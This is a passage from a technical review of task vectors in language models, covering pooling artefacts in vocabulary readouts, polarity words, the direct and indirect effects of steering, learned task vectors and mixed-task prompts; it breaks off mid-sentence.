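Averaging weakens each answer in proportion to the number of different answers. A toy example shows when this could favour polarity words. Suppose that every word has its own direction in the unembedding, at right angles to all others, and that each few-shot state contains one unit of its answer. States from the capitals task also contain 0.2 units of "city", whichever capital is correct. With balanced prompts, the averages are

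```
sentiment = 0.5 positive + 0.5 negative
capitals  = 0.01 Paris + 0.01 Rome + ... (100 capitals) + 0.2 city
```

Now suppose a researcher averages the vectors of ten tasks to find out what task vectors have in common. Three of the tasks are about sentiment, one is about capitals, and the other six have unrelated answers. The pooled scores are

```
positive, negative:  3 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.15 each
city:                0.2 / 10     = 0.02
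each capital:        0.01 / 10    = 0.001
```

Polarity words would top the list, followed by their near-synonyms, even though seven of the ten tasks don't involve polarity words. If "favourable" has a cosine of 0.6 with "positive" instead of being at right angles to it, it scores 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. This is more than four times the score of "city", although "favourable" is not an answer in any of the prompts.

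The effect depends on pooling. When researchers read each vector separately, normalisation before the unembedding removes differences in length. The capitals vector has a length of √(100 × 0.01² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22, so "city" scores 0.2/0.22 ≈ 0.89. The sentiment vector has a length of about 0.71 and its two labels score 0.71 each, so "city" stands out more in the capitals list than "positive" does in the sentiment list. Sentiment prompts also can't add "positive" to the readout of a vector computed only from prompts about capitals.

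In separate readouts, labels from a small set are more likely to outrank the irrelevant material that real vectors also contain. If both vectors included 0.3 units of some fragment, the fragment would outrank "city" but not "positive". This could help explain why GPT-J's sentiment list is cleaner than most.

A baseline can also introduce pooling if a researcher subtracts the average over all tasks from each task's vector. In the toy example, "positive" and "negative" would then score 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 in a sentiment vector but −0.15 in the capitals vector, putting them at the bottom of the capitals list. Those negative scores would come only from the other tasks in the baseline, but someone who reads the bottom of the list as the opposite of the task might conclude that naming capitals suppresses sentiment.

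### Crowding by related words

One component of a vector can fill a whole top-ten list if many tokens point in similar directions. In GPT-J's list for sentiment, variants of two words take up four of the five places. Related words such as "favourable" could fill a longer list in the same way.

Yang and colleagues tested whether sentiment words lie close enough together for their method of finding recognition heads, which assumes that the directions of the prompt's labels also cover other possible labels. They chose 18 words:

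- positive, favourable, pleasing, enjoyable, satisfying, delightful, uplifting, entertaining and excellent
- negative, unfavourable, disappointing, unpleasant, dissatisfying, distasteful, depressing, regrettable and terrible

For each word, they measured how much of its unembedding vector w lies in the span of the other 17, and how much lies in the span of 17 random tokens:

```
related = ‖ projection of w onto the span of the other 17 sentiment words ‖
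random  = ‖ projection of w onto the span of 17 random tokens ‖
```

If all unembedding vectors pointed in random directions, 17 of them would capture on average 17/4,096 ≈ 0.4% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional vector, or about 6% of its length. Real unembedding vectors share features, so random tokens may capture more. In all six models, the projections onto related words were still substantially longer than those onto random tokens, and the differences were highly significant in a paired statistical test.

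It is less clear that sentiment is the reason. Random tokens include word fragments, pieces of code and characters from other scripts, whereas the 18 words are all English adjectives. These words may share directions for being adjectives or for being fairly common in English text. Some, such as "favourable" and "unfavourable", also share a stem. A fairer comparison would use neutral adjectives of similar frequency, such as "wooden" and "circular".

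The test also doesn't show whether one component would raise all 18 words. A span includes negative multiples of its vectors, so "terrible" would lie in the span of "excellent" even if the two pointed in exactly opposite directions. In that case, a component that raised "excellent" would lower "terrible". Crowding can produce a list with both kinds of word only if they all have a positive cosine with some common direction, and the length of a projection can't show whether they do.

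Even if polarity words do cluster together, crowding doesn't favour sentiment over other subjects. City names and months probably form clusters too, and GPT-J's list for capitals consists largely of cities. Crowding can turn a small evaluative component into a full list of polarity words, but something else must produce that component. Crowding also makes the number of polarity words a poor measure of evidence, because ten near-synonyms may reflect a single component.

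A more informative test is whether the list contains words from one end of the scale or both. If the vector represents the set of allowed answers, we would expect it to contain what the two labels share, which promotes both words, whereas a judgement would contain the contrast between them, which promotes one and suppresses the other.

A score designed for one of these components will miss the other. For a task that reverses the sentiment of a text, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses the direction

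```
d_sent = (mean embedding of negative words − mean embedding of positive words) / its length
```

This makes sense for that task, since the output should move from one end of the scale to the other. But the pooled vector in the toy example would score zero even though "positive" and "negative" are its top two words, because both have 0.15. Anyone searching for polarity words in general needs to measure the sum of the two ends as well as the difference.

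### An answer before its label

A prompt for classifying reviews can use "cat" in place of "positive" and "dog" in place of "negative". The model might first work out that a review is negative and then convert this answer into "dog". *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) calls these two steps inference and verbalisation, and tests whether they take place in different layers.

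They used pairs of prompts with different test cases. The source prompt has the usual labels, such as "true" and "false", while the target prompt has "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". They chose pairs whose correct answers differ, so the source run gives "true" and the target run gives "dog". They then copied the last token's hidden state at one layer from the source run into the target run. The new output indicates what the copied state contained.

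| Output of the target run | Content of the copied state |
|---|---|
| "dog" | No usable answer yet |
| "cat" | The answer, in a form that later layers can still convert into the target's labels |
| "true" | The source's label |

In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output as "dog". In layers 18 to 20, the output was the converted answer, "cat" in this example, in at least 70% of cases for nearly all sets of labels. From layer 21 on, "true" gradually took over. These results come from a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The same sequence appeared with film reviews, in three larger or differently trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, and with label pairs such as "yes" and "no", "black" and "white", and "foo" and "bar".

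Tao and colleagues tested whether the copied state may contain only the source's sentences, which the target run's later layers then classify. They gave the source prompt a different task with the same kind of sentence pairs, such as telling government documents from fiction. The examples in the target prompt didn't reveal this task. The output still matched the source's answer more often than chance in all but one setting, although the results varied more. The state must therefore contain more than the sentences. It might contain the finished answer, or the source's task together with the sentences, in which case later layers would still have to work out the answer.

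Classifiers showed a similar pattern across layers. Tao and colleagues trained one at each layer of Gemma-7B to distinguish "true" from "false" in prompts with the usual labels, then tested it on prompts with other labels. On the other labels, the classifiers worked well in layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last eight layers, while accuracy on the usual labels rose throughout the network. The late states still contain the answer, but in a form that depends on the label words.

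These experiments make it plausible that polarity words appear in a readout even when the prompt never uses them. If the shared answer in the middle layers lies near the unembedding vectors of the usual labels, the logit lens would show "positive" or "negative" before it shows "cat" or "dog". Swaps and classifiers can't establish that the shared answer lies near those vectors, because a direction may distinguish two answers without resembling the words for them.

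In the news-topic experiments, when the target prompt used arbitrary labels for four topics, swaps in the middle layers sometimes produced words that were not labels in either prompt, such as "science", "technology" and "politics". The first two could be versions of the source label "sci/tech", but "politics" is further from the source label "world" and looks more like an ordinary description of the topic. This hints that the later layers could turn the copied state into a natural word for the answer instead of the required label.

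This explanation applies to the middle of the network but not to the layers near the end. Layers 18 to 20 of Gemma-7B lie at 64–71% of its depth, where the late layers begin. A researcher who calls layer 20 late might see polarity words there even when the task uses arbitrary labels, but "cat" and "dog" should have replaced them by the final layers. The effect should also be stronger in single hidden states than in vectors averaged over balanced prompts, where the contrast between the two answers cancels.

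### A direction for good and bad

A model might also represent how good or bad something is, whether or not the task requires it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started with template sentences about films, half with positive adjectives and half with negative ones, and looked for the direction that separates the hidden states at the two kinds of adjective.

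Five methods, including the difference between the two means, clustering and a trained classifier, produced similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and none had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. GPT-4 classified most of the tokens with the most extreme values along these directions in ordinary web text as positive or negative.

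To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the component along it. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping in a single layer reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases with the best method, which finds the direction by optimising its effect on the output. The other four methods reversed 12–17% of predictions, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. Directions from the template sentences generalised best to real reviews when the swap was made in the middle layers.

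A task vector could pick up some of this direction by accident. If the texts in a translation task are mostly cheerful, the average hidden state may lean towards the positive end, and the readout may slightly favour positive words. But Tigges and colleagues studied texts and tasks that involve sentiment, so their results don't show that the direction is noticeably strong in a vector for translation or capitals.

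Such a direction is readable in words at some layers but not others. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from six Gemma 2 models. Each vector is the average hidden state over stories about one emotion minus the average over all the stories, with the directions that dominate emotionally neutral dialogues removed. The direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 27–32% of their variance. An emotion's position along it correlates at 0.71–0.78 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotion is.

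For the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens, Hollowell recorded how highly each emotion's vector ranks its own word among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the median rank was already within the top 10,000 at the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, which have 46 layers, the median rank started near chance and improved slowly. The table shows the base version.

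| Layer | Median rank of the emotion's own word |
|---|---|
| First | about 127,700 |
| 21 | about 25,500 |
| 23 | about 6,300 |
| 29 | within the top 1,000 |
| 34 | within the top 100 |

Yet in the 27-billion-parameter models, vectors built only from the embedding table already correlate with the human ratings of pleasantness at about 0.5. So when emotion words first appear in a late readout of a large model, information about the emotion may have been present for many layers in a form that the unembedding doesn't reveal.

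Positive emotion words become readable no later than negative ones in all six models, but negative words are more readable by the end. If the same held for task vectors, a late list could lean towards negative words without any negative evaluation in the model. This is far from certain, because the method is designed to isolate emotions and task vectors usually aren't.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) seems to find the reverse order, but its result is weak evidence about polarity words. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, patching hidden states from messages about bad news had its peak effect at 14–27% of the network's depth, compared with 53–66% for good news. These figures measure the depth at which a message can influence the reply, not the depth at which a word is readable. The "negative" words in the paper's score are also mostly neutral, including "okay", "noted"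 and "fine". Finally, the paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, although bad news should lower the score. Taken literally, this definition would select a layer where patching bad news has little of the expected effect.

### Words that signal an error

Perhaps the best candidate for an evaluative readout outside sentiment tasks comes from mathematics. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and let the model continue. Often the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the model still gave the correct final answer. On a set of school maths problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%.

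Using 1,000 problems, Phan and colleagues averaged the hidden state during the final answer in runs that recovered from an error, then subtracted the same average for ordinary runs. They call the result the critique vector. The table shows its top six tokens in two models, with translations of the Chinese ones.

| Rank | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrongly | Wait |
| 2 | Nope | "but actually" (Chinese) |
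| 3 | "and also" (Chinese) | "but" or "yet" (Chinese) |
| 4 | really | however |
| 5 | that | but |
| 6 | Actually | "however" (Chinese) |

Only the first two words in the Qwen3-4B list clearly express a verdict. Most of the DeepSeek list consists of words that introduce a contrast, such as "but", which are not usually considered polarity words. A model about to correct itself could plausibly produce either list, so the words may reflect the start of a correction rather than a judgement that something is wrong. The order within the lists is also weak evidence, since in Qwen3-4B the logit for "Nope" (1.72) is only 0.12 higher than the logit for "that" (1.60).

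Adding the vector to the hidden states made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. What the vector represents is less certain. Phan and colleagues built it by comparing runs with corrupted reasoning to clean runs, which differ in their text as well as in whether the model had an error to fix. They found that runs with the same kind of corrupted reasoning still differed internally depending on whether the model recovered, so the corrupted text can't explain everything, but the vector will still include some effect of that text.

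The critique vector's leading tokens in Qwen3-4B include "wrongly" and "Nope" but not "correctly" or "Yes", whereas sentiment lists contain both labels. A one-sided list fits a judgement better than a set of possible answers. It also follows from how the researchers built the vector, since subtracting runs without an error from runs with one should leave words that go with errors. Other tasks would have to produce the same words for them to count as a general feature of late layers.

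### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different when the labels, the tasks or the vectors change. The table gives the expected result for a late-layer readout.

| Cause of the polarity words | Sentiment task with arbitrary labels | Tasks without sentiment | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity words as answers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pooling with sentiment tasks | Absent if all tasks use arbitrary labels | Absent once the pool excludes sentiment tasks | Absent |
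| Answer inferred before its label | Present around the middle, absent near the end | Absent | Absent |
| Direction for good and bad | May remain | May remain | Absent |
| Preference for common or clustered words | May remain | May remain | May be present |

The prompt can easily use arbitrary labels, such as 0 and 1, instead of "negative" and "positive", with the digits swapped in half the prompts so that neither always stands for the same sentiment. If "positive" still ranks highly in the last layers, the label words can't be the cause. But the reviews would still contain words like "beautifully" and "terrible". A second task on the same reviews, such as repeating the first word, would show whether the polarity words come from classifying the reviews or just from reading them.

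A set of tasks meant to exclude sentiment must also leave out true/false questions and, to be safe, antonyms. Capitals, plurals, past tenses and number sorting would be suitable. Researchers should read each task's vector separately before averaging, so that a few tasks with strong answer words can't dominate the result. If they subtract a baseline, it should come from the same restricted set.

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the task vector. When Hollowell passed such vectors through the readout, the emotion words ranked near chance, so the unembedding alone does not favour them. But random vectors lack the features that all real hidden states share. A stricter control would average real hidden states from unrelated text, at the same kind of token and layer, and scale the result to the length of the task vector. If these averages also promote "good" and "wrong",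 the words have little to do with any task.

A late-layer readout can contain many polarity words because those words are common. Suppose a lexicon contains 500 polarity tokens and the vocabulary has 128,000. Ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would include 10 × 500/128,000 ≈ 0.04 polarity tokens on average. If a vector only promotes common tokens, so that the ten are effectively drawn from the 5,000 most common, and 300 of those are in the lexicon, the average rises to 10 × 300/5,000 = 0.6, about 15 times as many. Each polarity word should therefore be paired with a neutral word of the same frequency and word class, to test whether the polarity words rank higher than their partners.

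Hollowell's results show that general features of text can change a readout considerably. In the 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, emotion words were readable in the early layers only after the main directions of neutral dialogues were removed. The lexicon also needs to cover more than English words, because caution and critique words both appeared in other languages, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found emoji among the top tokens of emotion vectors.

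The count should also hold across neighbouring layers. *SV-Detect* (2026), which reads steering vectors for detecting machine-written text, treats tokens that appear at only one layer as probable artefacts. To test the remaining difference between task vectors and controls, researchers can borrow the permutation method of *Steerable but Not Decodable*. They would shuffle the task and control labels 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With 12 tests, each result would need a p-value below 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004 to be significant.

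## How does a task vector change the next-token distribution?

A vocabulary readout lists the words that a task vector would favour if it went straight to the unembedding. Researchers usually insert the vector much earlier, so it affects the output along two paths. On the direct path, the residual stream carries the vector to the unembedding, where it raises some logits and lowers others. On the indirect path, the vector changes what later attention heads and MLPs compute, and their outputs change the logits. A fixed vector on the direct path can make a model answer with one of the allowed labels, but the rest of the computation has to determine which one.

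Suppose a researcher adds αv to the last token's hidden state after some layer, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. The residual stream is a sum, so the final hidden state becomes

```
h_L + αv + Δ
```

where Δ contains all changes in the outputs of later heads and MLPs. The final normalisation divides this state by a scale s. If s stays fixed, then

```
change in logit i = α (u_i · v) / s  +  (u_i · Δ) / s
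                    direct path         indirect path
```

Here u_i is the unembedding row for token i, with each entry multiplied by the normalisation's learned factor γ. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) folds γ into the unembedding in the same way.

### What the direct path can supply

Since only differences between logits matter, the direct effect is easiest to express in odds. The vector multiplies the odds between tokens i and j by

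```
exp( α (u_i − u_j) · v / s )
```

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the next-token distribution, so *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* removes this shared component before ranking the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. Two vectors of equal length can have very different direct effects if the unembedding amplifies one much more than the other.

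The table shows a toy vocabulary of four words at the final colon of the film prompt without its examples.

| Token | Logit before | Shift | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | +3 | 4 | 10.7% | 56.8% |
| negative | 0.5 | +3 | 3.5 | 6.5% | 34.5% |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| the | 3 | −1 | 2 | 78.9% | 7.7% |

The vector raises the two labels' combined probability from about 17% to 91% but leaves the odds of "positive" against "negative" at 1.65. Shifts of 4, 4, 1 and 0 would give the same probabilities. The most probable word changes from "the" to "positive", which is the wrong label because the review is negative.

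A different vector could shift "negative" by 4 instead of 3 and correct this answer. But a fixed vector shifts the prediction for every review in the same direction, which improves accuracy only if the model generally favors "positive" too much.

In a real model, the vector also changes the scale from s to s′, which multiplies all logits after the shift by s/s′ and so changes the probabilities. If the scale doubled in the toy example, the labels would have a combined probability of 78% and the odds between them would fall to 1.28. As α grows, the original state contributes less, and the output approaches the vector's own readout for every query. This may partly explain why strongly amplified "Python" heads made a model repeat "Python" instead of writing code.

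### Separating the two paths

A vector inserted after the last layer has only a direct path. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared such vectors with ones inserted at earlier layers. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems, and added them at every token. Their vectors aren't task vectors, but they act through the same two paths.

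In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. The token it promoted most was "To", and it changed the output mainly at the first generated token. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt without any vector, accuracy rose by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Changing one word can affect accuracy this much because the model continues from whatever opening it has written.

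For answers longer than one token, the position of the vector matters too. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) considers only changes to the prompt's hidden states. After the last layer, such a change can directly affect only the first answer token, because the model predicts each later token from the state at the preceding answer token, and no layers remain to carry the change there. A different first token may still change the tokens that follow.

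A vector added one layer earlier can act through both paths. Sinii and colleagues trained such a vector and then let it bypass parts of the last layer. When it bypassed the whole layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only the attention heads, more than half of the gain remained in that model and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vector therefore works partly through the unembedding and partly through the MLP, and depends less on attention.

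When the effect of an earlier layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer, so the earlier vectors didn't simply turn into the later ones. At the output, however, the average effects of vectors from all but the last layer were similar to each other, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's average effect had a cosine similarity of only around 0.21 with theirs.

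### Training a task vector

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, applied the same idea to tasks from in-context learning. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the study of task recognition heads. They keep the model's weights fixed, add a vector θ to a hidden state and adjust θ by gradient descent to minimise

```
loss(θ) = −log P(correct answer | query without examples, θ)
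```

averaged over training queries. Training lasts for up to ten rounds of 100 queries and stops early if accuracy on separate queries hasn't improved for two rounds. The loss never refers to a few-shot prompt, so θ need not resemble anything the model computes from examples.

The seven tasks were naming capital cities, giving antonyms, capitalising a word's first letter, and four classification datasets on film reviews, question types and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy with a vector inserted at the last token in the middle of each network. The last column gives accuracy with a vector trained and inserted at the fourth token instead. "Copied state" refers to the method of Hendel and colleagues.

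| Model | Layer | Copied state | Function vector | Learned vector | Learned vector at fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 of 40 | 27.7% | 41.6% | 80.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 of 28 | 42.6% | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.1% |

In three larger models, the learned vectors reached 76–81%, compared with 81–85% for prompts with eight examples. The vectors can also add to the effect of examples. In Llama 3 8B, inserting a learned vector into eight-example prompts gave 84.5%, while inserting a function vector gave 53.9%.

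The learned vectors were trained on many labelled queries, including 240 words for the antonym task, so they could contain information that a handful of examples would not have produced. The method is a small form of fine-tuning. On film reviews, a single vector of 4,096 numbers reached 92.9%, slightly more than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that reached 91.6% with twice as many trained numbers. The results show how much a vector can make a model do, but not how much of this a model does with a vector it forms itself when it reads examples.

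Learned vectors also work fairly well in late layers, where extracted vectors mostly fail. Yang and colleagues conclude that no layer is too late for a model to use a task vector. The direct path may explain much of this late-layer success, since a late vector can make the label words more likely while the query's state already favours the right one. A model that only guessed among the labels would still average about 21% accuracy on the seven tasks, assuming balanced labels and no correct answers on the three word tasks.

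The results at the fourth token are the best evidence for the indirect path. The model predicts the answer from the last token, so a vector added at an earlier token can influence the answer only through attention. Some prompts for the three word tasks may be so short that the fourth token is also the last. But in Llama 2 7B, even if the learned vector scored perfectly on those tasks, it must have averaged at least 64% on the four classification tasks. Extracted vectors scored below 4% at this position. Moving the learned vector to the fourth token hurt accuracy more in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 76% to 36%.

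### How attention heads use the vector

An attention head transforms what it reads with two matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, which together form its OV circuit. If θ enters the last token's state, the head's output there gains an extra term, which, leaving normalisation aside, is

```
c · W_O W_V θ
```

where c is the attention that the last token pays to itself. A head can thus pass on a transformed version of the vector even if its attention weights don't change at all.

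To test this route, Yang and colleagues computed W_O W_V θ for every head after the insertion layer, summed the results, scaled the sum to the length of θ, and inserted it in place of θ. This restored much of the original gain in five of eight models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. In a variant, they also added θ to the final state to restore the direct path. This made practically no difference, so the direct path seems to contribute very little for a vector from the middle layers.

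The reconstruction only approximates what happens in the model. It counts all heads equally, regardless of their attention weights, and inserts their contributions all at once, so they pass through the later heads again. A version that added each layer's contribution at its own layer worked less well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to differences in the size of hidden states between layers. The test also leaves out any direct response of the MLPs to θ.

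Disabling heads gave more consistent results. Each head's score was the size of its output multiplied by the sensitivity of the correct answer's probability to that output. In all eight models, disabling the top 10% of heads did far more damage than disabling a random 10%. The top heads were most common just after the insertion layer, and in five models they became more common again near the end. They also attended more to the last few tokens, where the vector was. Some of them may simply process the query. Ruling this out would require measuring how much damage disabling them does when the model answers correctly without a vector.

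### Rotation and scaling

For film reviews, Yang and colleagues added a vector at layer 8 or layer 24 of Llama3.1-8B's 32 layers and tracked the hidden state through the layers that followed. The state began moving towards the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative" immediately when the vector was added at layer 24, but only after several layers when it was added at layer 8. The effect changed from delayed to immediate between layers 18 and 20, where the states of ordinary few-shot prompts also start to align with the labels.

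Learned vectors from late layers also have the kind of readout discussed in the previous section. In Llama3-8B, the top ten tokens for the layer 24 vector are all variants of "positive" and "negative". These are the labels in the training data, so the answers alone can explain the list.

The researchers then asked whether a single matrix M could describe what all the later layers do to a vector:

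```
θ M ≈ final state with θ − final state without θ
```

If they had used the same θ for every prompt, M would have had to explain only what happens to that one vector. They therefore added different random noise to θ each time, half as long as θ itself. Since the effect on the logit of "positive" is θ · (M w_pos), with w_pos as that word's unembedding vector, M w_pos is the direction that raises this logit most. They built a new vector from this direction and the corresponding one for "negative":

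```
θ_new = M w_pos + M w_neg, scaled to the length of θ
```

The new vector combines both labels' directions without using information about which label is correct, much like the vector in the toy example. At most layers, it worked about as well as the trained vector. For film reviews, a vector may need to supply little more than the label space, because the model can already judge the review. The two datasets that share the labels "true" and "false" also support this idea, since their learned vectors resembled each other more than those of other pairs of tasks did.

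To see why early and late vectors behave differently, Yang and colleagues split M into a rotation Q and a stretch S, so that θ M = θ Q S. In a two-dimensional example where the label direction is (0, 1), an early vector (1, 0) has no component in that direction. Suppose Q rotates it by 90 degrees to (0, 1), and S then triples the second dimension to give (0, 3). A late vector that starts at (0, 1) needs only the stretch.

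In the real models, the rotation alone turned early vectors much closer to the labels' unembedding vectors. The matrix rotated vectors less when they were inserted at later layers. Part of this trend follows from the architecture, because the residual stream carries θ forward unchanged and M must be the identity after the last layer. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that early vectors end up near the label words, so the direction in which they turn is the interesting result.

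M has nearly 17 million entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but it was fitted to data from at most 1,000 prompts, so many entries depend on the fitting procedure. The fit also doesn't take the query as an input, so M can describe only the average change over all reviews, not how the same vector produces "positive" for one review and "negative" for another.

### Matching the few-shot distribution

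A steered model may give the same answer as one with examples but with very different confidence. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measure this difference as

```
d_NTP = average over queries of KL( P_few-shot ‖ P_steered )
      = average over queries of Σ_c P_few-shot(c) · log[ P_few-shot(c) / P_steered(c) ]
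```

The sum runs over the labels c only, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

By design, this measure does not reflect whether the vector supplies the label space. In the toy example, the labels' rescaled probabilities are 62% and 38% both before and after steering. If a few-shot prompt gave "positive" 10% and "negative" 90%, the distance would be 0.60 both times, even though the vector raises the labels' combined probability from 17% to 91%.

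Kwon and colleagues compared distance and accuracy for four existing methods on four datasets and two models, with 20 different sets of examples each. Smaller distances went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6. This is expected when the few-shot prompt is usually right. Measuring the distance doesn't require correct labels for the test queries.

They also designed a method to reduce the distance. It works after the last layer, where only the direct path remains, but replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the query:

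```
v(x) = W h(x)
```

Here h(x) is the final state for query x without examples. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries, fits W so that h(x) + v(x) is close to the state with examples. This takes 256 unlabelled queries and no gradient descent. A smaller error in the hidden states lowers an upper bound on d_NTP but doesn't guarantee a smaller d_NTP.

The dependence on the query is essential. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fixed vector, computed as the average difference between states with and without examples, gave 55.7% accuracy over eight datasets and a distance of 0.694. The linear map gave 75.2% and a distance of 0.147. The fixed vector did worse than the model without a vector, which scored 63.5% in the main comparison.

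Suppose, for instance, that the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" is 0.5 for good reviews and −0.5 for bad ones when the prompt has no examples. With examples, this gap is 5 for good reviews and −3 for bad ones. The average change is +1, and adding it to the original gaps gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the model calls every review positive. A linear map can reproduce 5 and −3 exactly by multiplying the original gap by 8 and adding 1. It can get the constant from a component that all the states share.

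The next table compares average accuracy on the eight datasets when the models could answer only with the allowed labels. "Tuned I2CL" is an earlier method that adds averaged attention and MLP outputs at every layer, with strengths trained on labelled data.

| Model | No vector | Function vector | Copied state | Linear map | Tuned I2CL | Up to 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 68.9% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 84.7% |
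| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.4% | 61.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.2% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 71.8% | 82.7% |

The 9.2 percentage point gain over earlier methods that the paper highlights is its best case, from LLaMA-2-13B. Across all five models, the linear map beats the best earlier method without gradient training by 5.7 points on average. Part of this lead comes from using more queries. When every method used the same 256 queries on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the lead fell from 4.7 to 2.9 points.

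Function vectors add only 0.8 to 3.3 points here, but they often help much more in tests where the model can answer with any word. This difference would make sense if they mainly contribute the label space, because the test here already rules out other words. Copied states add 5 to 11 points, so they must also help the model choose between labels, or at least correct a bias towards some of them.

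A method that imitates the few-shot distribution also imitates its mistakes. On a dataset of objective and subjective sentences, LLaMA-2-7B reached only 54.5% accuracy with examples and 50.3% with the linear map. Tuned I2CL, which had access to correct labels, reached 81.6%. Kwon and colleagues found a similar effect when they transferred task information from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. Average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%, but accuracy on question types, where the larger model did worse with examples than the smaller one, fell from 84.3% to 71.2%.

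### Mixing two tasks

A prompt may also contain examples of more than one task. In an early study of such prompts, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 70B additions with the answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each. For "91 + 83", the model divided its probability among the four correct forms, with 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. They describe the output roughly as a mixture:

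```
P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ_t P(output | task t, prompt) · P(task t | prompt)
```

Models can divide probability between tasks without having seen mixed prompts in training. A small GPT-2 trained only on single-task prompts split its probability about equally between two tasks when half the examples in a prompt came from each.

The researchers then tried to produce the same effect in Llama-3 8B without examples, by patching in a weighted average of two task vectors:

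```
v_mix = λ v_1 + (1 − λ) v_2
```

One pair of tasks was to copy the first or the second of two items, and another was to translate numbers into German or Italian. Both answers received noticeable probability, and the balance between them shifted with the weight λ, though it followed λ less closely than it followed the share of examples in a mixed prompt. Irrelevant outputs also received more probability, but in the translation test the two correct answers usually remained the most likely.

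Xiong and colleagues do not settle the reason, but the direct path suggests a possible one. Averaging two vectors averages their logits, not their probabilities. Suppose the first vector gives logits of 6 to answer A, 0 to answer B and 4 to an irrelevant word, while the second swaps the values for A and B. Either vector alone gives its own answer a probability of 88% and the irrelevant word 12%. An equal mixture of the two distributions would give A and B 44% each. Averaging the logits instead gives 3, 3 and 4, so A and B get 21% each and the irrelevant word gets 58%, because both vectors give it a moderately high logit. The real vectors were inserted at an earlier layer, so later layers could have strengthened or weakened this effect.

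The mixture also rarely lasts beyond the first token. Once the model has started one task's answer, it tends to continue with that task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. Later work also found limits before that point. For example, Dong and colleagues' task vectors performed poorly on prompts that mixed both translation directions.

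## Can a vector carry a task when its readout makes no sense?

A vector added at an early layer acts mainly through the later layers, so it could work well even if its own readout were meaningless. Todd and colleagues likewise describe function vectors as triggers for a procedure, and the top tokens of their French vector looked like nonsense. Nadaf's preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the same pattern in newer models. Some vectors raise accuracy above 90%, although hardly any of their top 50 tokens are correct answers. Nadaf also claims that many vectors steer a model through channels the logit lens can't detect, but the evidence for this claim is much weaker because the steering scores and the lens scores measure different things.

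A toy model shows how a vector can work without promoting any answer. Suppose that a state has one number for the country France, one for a task signal and one for the word "Paris", and that the unembedding reads only the last of these. One MLP neuron computes

```
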